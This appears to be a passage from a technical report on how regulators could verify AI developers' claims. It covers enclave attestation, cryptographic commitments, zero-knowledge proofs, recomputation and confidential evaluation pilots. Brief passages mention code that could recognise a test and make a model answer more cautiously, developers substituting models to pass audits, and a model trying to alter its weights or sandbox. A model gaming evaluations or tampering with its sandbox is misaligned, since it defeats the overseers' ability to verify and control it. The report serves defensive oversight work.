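Between April and September 2025, NCC Group also reviewed Private AI Compute, Google's service for requests from its phones (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*). The review took 100 person-days, including 15 for the public summary. It covered the overall architecture, the encrypted connections, the server that receives requests, the system that hides users' internet addresses, the transparency log, and the controls on crash reports and outgoing traffic.

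The review did not cover the confidential computing platform, which uses AMD's SEV-SNP, or the phone apps. It therefore provides no independent evidence about the hardware isolation that the rest of the system depends on. For some checks, the reviewers also had to rely on what Google told or showed them. For example, they lacked permission to inspect crash handling directly, so Google demonstrated it over a shared screen.

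NCC Group reported 11 findings, of which three were medium severity, four low and four informational. Two of the medium findings could let an attacker overload the service, and the third could let someone identify a user from the timing of requests. Google said it was working on fixes for the first two. It called the third a theoretical risk, because the number of people using the service makes requests hard to match to individuals.

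The reviewers' observations about the log matter more for an audit. Google publishes hashes of its programs before they handle traffic, but only Google and auditors it gives internal access could check whether the running service matched them. Some programs also appeared to depend on configuration files that the log didn't track. The instructions for auditors didn't explain how to check that the keys used to sign entries were genuine, so an auditor following them would have accepted entries signed with any key.

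In Google's system, a central Google service, rather than the user's phone, checks the enclaves' reports and issues the tokens that servers need to communicate. Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well against a rogue employee, and that data could be exposed only if "Google, as a whole organization," decided to expose it. A regulator auditing Google would have to consider that case. Google said in the same document that it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

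### When the code is secret

Bakos Lang and colleagues write that fully verifiable transparency would require all files to be open source and covered by attestation. Developers are unlikely to agree to that, because the software that runs a model efficiently gives them a commercial advantage. Google DeepMind has acknowledged gaps in the builds behind its Gemini pilot. There are three main ways to verify software without publishing it.

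The regulator, or experts it appoints, could read the code without making it public. Meta already lets outside reviewers examine model weights under non-disclosure agreements, and the European Commission can request source code under the AI Act. The two WhatsApp audits took about 180 person-days in total, for one service whose code was still changing. The AI Office's small evaluation unit could not inspect every release of every model this thoroughly. It would have to focus on the parts that changed, which requires a reliable record of each version.

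**Lists of permitted operations.** A small, published program could run the secret code in a closed-off part of the enclave and allow it only the operations that inference needs, such as reading the weights, doing arithmetic and returning text. The published program must enforce the list. Google restricts which internal services its programs may contact, but acknowledges that a malicious program could ignore those restrictions. Even an enforced list mainly keeps the evaluator's questions confidential. Secret code limited to these operations could still recognise a test and make the model answer more cautiously.

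**Attested builds** let the public confirm that a particular body of source code produced the running program, without seeing the code. They don't show whether the code does what its developer claims, so they are useful mainly after someone has inspected it.

Combining inspection with an attested build at a neutral host is probably the most practical arrangement. The regulator would read all the code once, the build would tie that code to a hash, and later inspections could cover only the changes. The public would have to trust the regulator's reading of the code instead of the developer's description of it.

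### Changes after launch

The launch measurement stays the same even if someone breaks into the program later. Hess and colleagues also reviewed a proposal by Meta to divide a service into separately updated applications, and warned that an application that escaped its compartment could give false measurements of itself. The regulator would then see approved values for software that was no longer running.

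*EXIA*, by Huang, Kao and colleagues, proposes measuring everything that enters the enclave while it runs. A more privileged part of the enclave hashes each input before the application receives it and adds the hash to a running total. Afterwards, the user calculates the expected total from the inputs they sent. If the host has added any other input, the totals differ.

In a prototype on AMD's SEV-SNP, the method added 0.47% to the training time of a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For inference with two small image-recognition networks, it added between 0.5% and 18%, depending on how many inputs they processed at once. The method works only if the verifier knows all the inputs. It therefore suits a fixed safety test, where the evaluator has the questions and the developer can supply a hash of the weights, much better than a public service, where each user knows only their own requests.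 It also doesn't detect hostile code that the developer declared as an expected input, so it can't replace the inspection.

### Readiness of software matching

The commercial services show that a phone can refuse to connect to software that is not listed in an outside log. The ratings are lower where the company that writes the software is also the one being checked.

| Component | Adversary | Readiness | Scale and conditions |
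|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a hardware report to an outside log | Operator, including a dishonest employee | In production use | WhatsApp; the log's operator must be honest |
| Reproducible build of all the software that serves a frontier model | Owner | Not yet shown | WhatsApp's images were only partly reproducible when auditors last reviewed them in 2025 |
| Inspection under secrecy, tied to the running software by an attested build | Owner, with the servers at a neutral host | Not yet shown | One model and one test; company-hired auditors have done the inspection part |
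| Hash of the weights as loaded, after conversion | Owner, with the servers at a neutral host | Not yet shown | Frontier models; needs an agreed method for different formats and numbers of GPUs |
| Measuring every input after launch | Operator, using software only | Shown only in research | Models of up to 124 million parameters, with inputs the verifier knows |

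## Cryptographic proofs and recomputation

Every check described so far relies on a signature from a chip, and researchers have extracted signing keys from machines that an audited company could easily own. Three other methods depend less on the hardware. A developer can publish a hash that commits the developer to particular weights or records, prove mathematically that those weights produced an answer, or let an auditor rerun some of the computation.

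### Commitments

A commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The developer computes

C = H(r, m)

where m is the data and r is a long random number that the developer keeps secret, and gives C to the regulator. To open the commitment later, it reveals r and m, and the regulator recomputes the hash. The developer cannot find different data that gives the same C. The random number matters for short records. Without it, anyone who suspected that a log entry read "test failed" could hash those words and compare. Weights are far too large to guess.

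A developer can commit to a whole log by publishing only the root of a hash tree, like those used in transparency logs. The developer can later reveal any single record and prove it was in the log, while keeping the rest secret.

Commitments are most useful when both sides make them early. If the developer commits to model M before it sees the questions, it can't retrain the model to pass and present the result as the original. If the evaluator commits to the questions and scoring code, it can't change the pass mark after seeing the answers.

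A commitment doesn't show that anyone ran the committed model, or that the developer provides that model to the public. A developer could also commit to twenty versions and open only the one that scored best, so the regulator has to tie each commitment to one declared version. If the developer writes a false entry in its log, the commitment preserves the false entry.

### How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

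A zero-knowledge proof can fill part of this gap by showing that the committed weights produced a particular answer. It takes five steps.

1. The developer rewrites the model as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers.
2. It commits to the weights and gives the commitment to the regulator.
3. It runs the circuit on an input x, keeps every intermediate value and obtains the output y.
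4. It constructs a proof that it knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy y = f(weights, x).
5. The regulator's software checks the proof against the commitment, x, y and the circuit. It never receives the weights.

The check can be much shorter than the computation because a random test exposes most errors. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the developer multiplies W by X and reports the product P, with one wrong entry:

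W = (2, 1 / 0, 3)  X = (1, 4 / 2, 5)  P = (4, 13 / 6, 16)

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. Multiplying X by them gives (9, 12), and multiplying (9, 12) by W gives (30, 36). Multiplying P by the same two random numbers gives (30, 38) instead, so P is wrong; its last entry should be 15. With 1 and 0, the verifier would have missed the error, so real systems draw from an enormous range. For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with about 69 billion for the full product.

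In this example the verifier sees W. A zero-knowledge proof applies related random tests to committed values, so the verifier learns only whether the values pass. The developer must commit to its claims before it learns the random numbers, or it could choose errors that cancel out in the tests.

Allen and colleagues warn that people in the cryptocurrency industry often say "zero-knowledge" when they mean any short proof of correct computation, and some of those proofs do not hide the inputs. A developer should check that a proof system hides its inputs before using it to prove anything about secret weights. A proof of inference protects the weights from the evaluator, but the developer still sees the test inputs because it has to run the model on them. A double-blind evaluation therefore still needs an enclave or something equivalent.

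### Proving times for language models

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives timings for zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Proving one inference took 388.3 seconds. The proof was 183 kB, and checking it took 2.36 seconds.

Without a proof, an H100 needs about 5 milliseconds to read that model's 14 GB of weights, which is roughly the minimum time for one token. A proof that covers a single token takes about 80,000 times as long as the inference. The ratio is lower for long texts, because a GPU can process many tokens of an existing text together. *DiFR* (2025) reports that a general-purpose system by Chen and colleagues needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model of the same size. That is more than 500,000 times as long as the inference. Even checking a zkLLM proof takes longer than generating a token.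 A proof lets the regulator check an answer without holding the weights, but it doesn't save any computing.

For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, *DiFR* gives 986 seconds to commit to the model and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. It then cites an extrapolation to a 2,000-token answer, which would take 23 days for the commitments and 18 days for the proofs. These figures overstate how long an audit would take. The weights don't change between tokens, so the developer can commit to them once. Once the answer exists, a single pass over the full text also recomputes the model's prediction at every position, so one sufficiently long proof could cover all 2,000 tokens.

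If each proof took 803 seconds and covered a whole answer, a test of 1,000 questions would take just over nine days on one machine, which is tolerable. GLM-5.1 has about 57 times as many parameters. If proving time grew in proportion, the same test would take about 530 days on one machine, or a little over five days on a hundred. That estimate is unreliable until someone tests it, because the prover must also hold a vast number of intermediate values in memory.

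*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the model separately, so many machines can work on different layers at once. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. The developer publishes a hash of the values passing between layers, and the verifier checks every layer's proof and compares the weight commitment with the announced model. The proofs are small, at about 6.9 kB per layer, but that figure applies to layers up to 768 numbers wide. That is the width of the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, while the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 is 4,096 wide.

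The lighter method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* checks only part of the computation and reveals some of the model's weights. The developer hashes all the intermediate values into a tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The verifier then picks a path through the network, and the developer reveals the values and weights along it. Checking them takes 12.44 milliseconds. Any one check can miss a false computation elsewhere in the network, so the verifier has to repeat the process.

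Each check also discloses part of the model. Roughly half of the 3.4 MB proof is weights and their hashes, so about 8,000 checks would disclose as much data as the whole 14 GB model. Overlapping paths would slow the disclosure, but a developer would still want to cap the number of checks or have the verifier run inside an enclave.

### What rounding to whole numbers loses

GPUs normally calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and can be very large or very small. An arithmetic circuit uses whole numbers, so the developer multiplies each value by a scale and rounds the result. With a scale of 1,000, the weight 0.7314 becomes 731.

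Small rounding errors build up from layer to layer. Suppose the model gives two possible next words scores of 2.3141 and 2.3139. Multiplied by 1,000 and rounded to whole numbers, both become 2,314, and the circuit may choose the word that the original model would have rejected. Everything after that word can then differ. The proof remains valid, but it applies to the rounded model and not to the one the public uses.

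A developer could avoid the gap by serving the rounded model. Otherwise the regulator would have to run the same questions through both versions and measure how often their answers differ, particularly in what they refuse. A finer scale reduces the rounding errors but makes the numbers larger and the proof slower. Functions that aren't simple sums and products add the most work. One of these is softmax, which turns a set of scores into proportions that add up to one. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers proofs about training, softmax accounts for 56 to 64% of proving time on four models with between one and two billion parameters.

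Whole numbers do have one advantage for an auditor: they give exactly the same result on every machine.

### Recomputation

An auditor can also check a sample of the developer's work by repeating it. The developer logs each job's input, settings, output and random seed (the number that determines any random choices), and the model's hash. The developer commits to the log before the auditor picks entries at random. The developer then reveals those entries, and the auditor runs the inputs through the committed weights and compares the results with the logged outputs.

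If a share f of the jobs is false, one randomly chosen job is honest with probability 1 − f. All k chosen jobs are honest with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one false job is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 300, P is about 95%.

| Share of jobs that are false | Samples needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
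| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These numbers barely depend on the size of the log, so 300 samples work about as well for ten billion jobs as for ten thousand. But sampling is poor at finding rare exceptions. If a log of a million jobs contains a single false one, the auditor must rerun 950,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. A safety test of 1,000 questions is small enough to rerun in full.

The auditor needs the model's weights to rerun a job, so the rerun has to take place on a machine that both sides accept, such as an isolated server at a neutral host. The auditor's staff could set up the server themselves and would know which machine produced the second result, so the developer could not forge it with a stolen attestation key. The developer would still have to trust the host's physical security, or an enclave, to keep the weights from leaking. Recomputation also checks only the jobs in the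 log, so detecting undeclared computation requires other evidence.

### Telling a false result from a rounding error

An honest rerun may not match the original exactly, because the order in which a machine adds floating-point numbers affects the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from the left gives 100, because each step rounds back to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. A GPU's order of addition can change with the number of chips, the number of requests it handles together and the software version.

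Numerical differences between runs are usually tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, after which the answers diverge. Comparing finished texts would therefore produce false alarms. The auditor can instead feed the logged answer into its own copy of the model and check whether the model was likely to choose each token. With the same random seed, the auditor can also predict the exact token, except in near ties. *DiFR* distinguishes methods that compare the model's internal values from those that check how it picked its tokens.

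The auditor then needs a threshold above which a difference counts as a mismatch. It can set one by running correctly reported jobs on every approved combination of hardware and software. A strict threshold will produce false alarms against honest developers. If 0.1% of correctly reported jobs exceed it, an audit of 300 such jobs has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, so a single mismatch should lead to a second run rather than a fine.

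A loose threshold lets some false jobs pass the comparison. If the comparison detects only half of the false jobs sampled, the probability of catching the developer becomes 1 − (1 − f/2)^k. For a developer with 1% false jobs, that probability falls from 95% to 78%, and the auditor needs 598 samples to bring it back to 95%.

A careful cheat would substitute a model whose outputs stay within the tolerance, such as a slightly compressed copy of the original. Averaging the differences over many tokens can help reveal the substitution. If random differences between honest runs are typically 0.02 per token, their average over 10,000 tokens is typically about 0.0002, and a constant shift of 0.001 would stand out. But a different chip can also cause a constant shift, so the auditor should rerun jobs on the same type of hardware where it can.

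### Evidence about training

Regulators also need facts about how a developer made a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate for a model that uses all its weights on every token is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would come to 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. An auditor can count the parameters in the finished weights but not the tokens used in training.

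An auditor can test the developer's account of training by recomputing parts of it. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model and commits to them and to the order of the data. The auditor picks stretches of training at random, reruns each from its starting snapshot on the declared data, and checks that the result is close to the next snapshot. For the smaller run above, rerunning 300 stretches, each one hundred-thousandth of the run, would need 1.8 × 10^22 operations. That would take just over three days on 64 processors, each doing 10^15 operations a second.

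Storage is harder, because the developer would need to keep 100,000 snapshots of at least 200 GB each, or at least 20 million GB in total. With fewer snapshots, each stretch between them is longer, so it takes more computation to repeat and rounding errors have more time to grow.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training exist only for much smaller jobs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves that a fine-tuning run followed declared rules on committed data. The method trains only small adapters and leaves the original weights unchanged, which shrinks the proof problem about tenfold. Each step of 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds to prove with the smaller adapter and 31.2 seconds with one twice the size. A laptop could check the final 4.1 MB proof in 181 milliseconds.

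Proving 10,000 training steps at 16.8 seconds each would take about two days on one prover. At the same rate, proving training on ten trillion tokens would take about 2,600 years, and the proof would still cover only changes to an adapter.

*zkLLMPoT* covers larger models, from 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, but its timings are for a single challenge of 512 tokens. Proving time rises from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds across that range, and verification takes less than half a second. Some of these figures are estimates fitted to smaller measurements. Committing to the weights takes a further 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, which would be 26 to 29 hours for a model the size of GLM-5.1. That would be reasonable for a step done once, but proving a complete training run is a far larger task than answering one challenge.

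An enclave could instead measure the training data as it loads, as the prototype described earlier did for a small language model, and sign a record that links the data to the finished weights. Both proofs and attestation can only confirm that the developer used the data it committed to. They don't show where the data came from, or that nobody trained the model further elsewhere.

Even a perfectly verified total of training compute would not account for all of a model's capability. Ansari notes that a developer can stay below a training threshold and make up the difference when the model is in use, for instance by letting it reason for longer or sample many answers.

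### The December 2026 cryptography warnings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, and the companies are withholding their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US standards agency NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

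The statement names no algorithm, so it does not show that attestation signatures are affected. One clue is that the US National Security Agency told operators of sensitive networks that week to look for several older methods, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Many digital signatures are based on elliptic curves, and the number in each name is the curve's size in bits.

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concludes from this list that 256-bit curves, including the widely used P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought (Valsorda, 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). The NSA has not confirmed that reading, but Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that Chrome will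 still accept authorities that use 2,048-bit RSA, an older type of key, which suggests that P-256 is now the weaker of the two. But Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told engineers to assume that RSA is affected too (Constantin, 2026, *Prince*).

The chip vendors' choices differ. Their published specifications, as they stood in 2025, give the following signatures.

| Technology | Key that signs the report | Keys that certify it |
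|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | P-256 | P-256 |
| AMD SEV-SNP | P-384 | 4,096-bit RSA |
| NVIDIA H100 | P-384 | P-384 |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | P-384 | P-384 |

If Valsorda is right, Intel's reports are the most exposed. Anyone able to break P-256 could derive Intel's private root key from its public certificate and forge reports without access to a server. The other three use methods that the NSA accepts as a stopgap.

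Probably few organisations could do this today. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid but expects its use to remain "the domain of national security". This is limited reassurance for an audit, because the companies that found the weaknesses are two of the developers a regulator would most want to audit. They also reported the weaknesses to the US government, which a European regulator may already count among its possible adversaries.

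NIST's main post-quantum replacements are ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys. The 2025 specifications for the four technologies in the table defined no post-quantum signature for attestation reports. The second version of Caliptra, the open root of trust, adds hardware for ML-DSA. The NSA (2026) warns that hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update and that some equipment may need replacing.

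The large cloud providers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle endorsed a faster move to post-quantum cryptography in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but without dates for attestation. The new methods can also fail. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system depended on. A regulator buying machines now should therefore ask which signature method the chip uses and whether firmware can change it.

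Two precautions are possible before new chips arrive. An eavesdropper could record weights or test questions on their way to an enclave and decrypt them years later, so both sides should require connections that use ML-KEM, which is already widely available. The regulator should also record the hash of every attestation report in an independent log on the day it arrives, which guards against backdated forgeries, as it does with stolen keys.

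The warnings matter for zero-knowledge proofs too. Many systems with short proofs, including zkLLM, rely on elliptic curves. Several of them use pairing-based cryptography, which is also on the NSA's list. Valsorda notes that most pairing-based methods use curves of about 256 bits. If those curves are broken, a developer could construct a valid proof of a false statement. Proof systems built only from hash functions avoid this risk but usually produce larger proofs. Hash commitments and recomputation don't need elliptic curves.

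### Readiness of proofs and recomputation

For a single safety test, the best of these options today is a cryptographic commitment followed by a full rerun on a neutral machine. It works on the model the public uses, takes about as much computation as running the test twice, and doesn't depend on a chip maker's signature. Zero-knowledge proofs would be better if the developer refused to let its weights leave its premises, but only for models far smaller than the ones regulators worry about most.

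| Method | Adversary | Readiness | Scale and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Owner who wants to swap a file or record later | In production use | Routine for software of any size; doesn't show which model ran |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Owner | Shown only in research | Up to 13 billion parameters, rounded to whole numbers; the developer sees the questions |
| Commitment with random openings | Owner | Shown only in research | 7 billion parameters; each check reveals some weights |
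| Recomputation of sampled inference | Owner, with the rerun at a neutral host | Shown only in research | Logged jobs only; needs tested thresholds for each type of hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Owner | Shown only in research | Small adapters only |
| Attested training data | Operator, using software only | Shown only in research | A 124-million-parameter language model |
| Verified data or computing total for frontier training | Owner | Not yet shown | Needs stored snapshots and a way to rule out unlogged training |
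| Post-quantum attestation reports | State able to break current signatures | Not yet shown | Any scale; may require new chips |

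## Confidential evaluations carried out so far

Cryptographic proofs alone cannot support a double-blind evaluation, in which the developer does not see the questions and the evaluator does not see the weights. The test has to run somewhere neither side can look into. *TRUCE* (2024) described two ways to do this. A third party that everyone trusts could host the test, or the owners could encrypt the model and the benchmark for an enclave, which would decrypt them, run the test and release the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) still reported a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has implemented. Three trials have begun to narrow that gap.

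### A rehearsal with public data

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the first trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* as, to their knowledge, the first practical test of H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation between two organisations.

Both organisations used public material, so neither put a secret at risk. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in place of its own models. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers, in place of a confidential dataset.

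Each organisation ran a server with OpenMined's PySyft software and loaded two versions of its asset, the real one and a mock with the same format but invented contents. A researcher could write the evaluation code against the mocks without seeing the real assets. The researcher submitted this code with rules on what it could use, what it could output and how it could run. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. Their servers then sent the real assets over encrypted connections to an enclave with an AMD SEV-SNP processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The enclave ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services checked the attestation reports.

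Writing and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, so the human steps took about 96% of the time. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a looser figure of "under two hours" for the run. It concludes that a government body and an AI company can negotiate and enforce joint control over an evaluation. The trial supports that conclusion for the procedure, but the two sides had little to negotiate because everything in the enclave was already public.

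Trask and colleagues list several gaps. The outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. On larger clusters, the timing of messages between GPUs might leak information about the model. Participants also found that the system showed too much technical detail, and they wanted something closer to the padlock that a web browser displays for a secure connection.

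### A signed test score

In the 2024 trial, one researcher received the result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step system, designed at the University of Cambridge, whose results outsiders could also check.

1. Prepare: the developer sends an encrypted model to an enclave, which converts it to a smaller number format. The enclave hashes both versions and signs a statement that the second came from the first.
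2. Audit: the developer sends the converted model to a new enclave, and the evaluator sends the test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps hostile code away from the rest of the system. It releases one combined score, and a transparency log records the score with a signed record of what produced it.
3. Use: another enclave loads the model for the public, compares its hash with the log and signs each reply, so that users can check which model answered them.

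After conversion, the hash of the original file does not identify the weights that run. The signed statement from the first step solves part of this problem by proving where the converted model came from, but it doesn't prove that the two versions behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a developer could deploy the full model and offer the audit of the converted one as a valid approximation.

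Schnabl and colleagues' own results give some reason for caution. Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in an AWS Nitro Enclave. Nitro doesn't support GPUs, so the model ran on four CPU cores with its weights reduced to four bits each. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which cover summarising news articles, answering multiple-choice knowledge questions and responding to toxic messages. They compared the enclave with two unprotected CPUs and with a GPU running the model at its usual 16 bits.

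| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct knowledge answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The converted model answered 7.5 percentage points fewer knowledge questions correctly in the enclave than the 16-bit model did on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference to the lower precision and a shorter limit on the length of text. A test for dangerous knowledge could therefore understate what the full model knows. The rates of toxic answers look closer, but 500 prompts are too few to establish that they are the same. For a true rate p and n prompts, chance alone typically shifts the measured rate by

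√( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.025 × 0.975 / 500 ) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

The gap between 2.4% and 2.6% amounts to a single answer in 500.

The paper's headline claim is that the benchmarks cost 21.7 times as much to run as GPU inference, but by its own figures the enclave costs about 48 times as much ($5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12). The 21.7 figure compares the GPU with the unprotected four-core processor, at $2.61. The enclave costs 2.2 times as much as that processor, which accounts for the difference.

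Encryption accounts for little of this overhead. The enclave was only 10% slower than running on the same four cores without it. It needed a larger rented machine, which doubled the cost, and the rest of the overhead came from using a CPU instead of a GPU. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and just over eight minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. Given later measurements on confidential GPUs, that estimate now looks pessimistic.

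The published procedure also has a gap that anyone copying it should close. The paper's text describes a signed record that ties the hashes of the model and the test to the score, but in its pseudocode the enclave signs only the two hashes and publishes the score separately. This is probably a slip, yet a system built exactly from the pseudocode would allow someone to attach a different score to a genuine signature. The pseudocode also omits protection against replayed messages, as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge.

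The Cambridge group took every role in the trial and used a public model and public questions. Anyone relying on the result has to trust Amazon.

### The 2026 double-blind pilot

The first trial with real secrets on both sides became public on 27 August 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit launched that January, tested it on prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a separate evaluation with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how the PySyft software managed the submission and approval of code in both evaluations.

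Google and its partners call Flash-Lite "frontier class", which is generous. Google had introduced it a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest model in its 2.5 family, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and it was small enough to run on one GPU.

The pilot addressed a problem that affects even honest developers. Benchmark questions sent through an API may accidentally end up in a later model's training data, and a good score is then weak evidence of that model's ability. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

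AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. No model had processed the prompts, and even most members of the working groups that wrote the benchmark's criteria had not seen them.

The test ran on Google's cloud, in a confidential virtual machine with an Intel TDX processor and one 80 GB H100 GPU. Trask and colleagues set out seven steps for this kind of evaluation.

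1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator gathers the prompts and the grading code.
2. One side rents and starts the enclave. This gives it one power that the other side lacks, which is to switch the enclave off.
3. Both sides ask the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can give the other a mock version of its asset to work with.
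5. Each side uploads its code and its secret asset. It may black out parts of the code.
6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code, and approves or rejects it.
7. Once the enclave has both approvals, it runs the test and sends the result to whichever parties they chose in advance.

Steps 5 and 6 address the risk that, when two parties share one machine, each could use its program to steal the other's secret. Commercial enclaves don't have this problem, because an ordinary customer needs protection from the cloud company and already knows its own software. If both programs were public, the two sides could read them and agree, but Google's code for running Gemini contains trade secrets, and an evaluator's grading method may be confidential too.

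Trask and colleagues address this by breaking the secret code down into operations too basic to be worth hiding, such as adding or multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). A tool called syft-restrict checks that the blacked-out passages call only operations on an agreed list, none of which can contact the network. The evaluator learns that the hidden code cannot send a prompt elsewhere, without learning the order in which Google's code multiplies its matrices. This is a working attempt to verify secret software using a list of permitted operations, the approach discussed earlier.

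AVERI encrypted the prompts before the run, decrypted the prompts and answers afterwards, and had its staff grade the answers. According to MINT Research, it then gave Google a confidential report that was mostly qualitative, with a little numerical data. No score for Gemini is public, and Trask and colleagues don't state how many prompts AVERI used. Their general design lets only summary figures leave the enclave, but the full answers left it in AVERI's run. An attestation could therefore at best authenticate the answers, and the score depends on AVERI's grading.

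The paper gives a computing overhead of less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article. The pilot's running time and overhead have not been published.

### Where the pilot fell short of its design

Trask and colleagues are open about three gaps, each of which concerns a safeguard in their own design.

| Safeguard | In the design | In the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of code | Each side reads the other's code, and a tool restricts the hidden parts | AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and the tool could not restrict all of it |
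| Operating system | Anyone can rebuild it from public source and compare hashes | The source is public and outsiders have validated the build process, but each build needs private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce it |
| Attestation | Each side checks the chip makers' signatures for itself | Google's services signed and verified the report |

The first gap arose because Google's software for running Gemini uses proprietary versions of many operations, and rewriting it with only open-source parts would have been too much work for the project. AVERI knowingly accepted this, so it could not confirm by inspection that nothing in Google's software could copy a prompt.

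Each gap might be tolerable if a different organisation were responsible for each part, but in the pilot Google wrote the uninspected code, built the operating system and owned the data centre. The chips came from Intel and NVIDIA, so the worry about Google's own TPUs doesn't apply, but AVERI relied on Google to check the chips' attestation. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, which announced the pilot, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The evidence supports a narrower claim, that individual Google employees could not read the prompts by ordinary means and that the prompts would not enter a training set by accident. It doesn't show that Google as a company could not have obtained them.

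Trask and colleagues also argue that breaking an enclave's guarantees would require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude. The physical attacks on enclaves are counterexamples, because a cloud company could carry them out alone.

The published procedure also includes no step in which the evaluator compares a hash of the model's weights with a value that Google had committed to. A regulator would notice this omission, which the paper doesn't list among its limitations. The measurements it describes cover the firmware, the operating system and the application software, but the weights arrived afterwards over an encrypted connection. As far as the procedure shows, AVERI had to trust Google that they were the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This was reasonable in a pilot meant to protect prompts, but an audit must first establish which model it is testing. The Cambridge prototype,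 though slow, did hash the weights.

Adding such a hash would take little work. AVERI could also test the model's identity without new software by sending throwaway prompts to both the enclave and the public version of Gemini and comparing the answers, though a close copy of the model might pass.

Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also help in testing very capable models. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its weights or its sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. Standard attestation covers only the launch, so a separate program inside the enclave would have to keep checking, and that program would need protection from the model.

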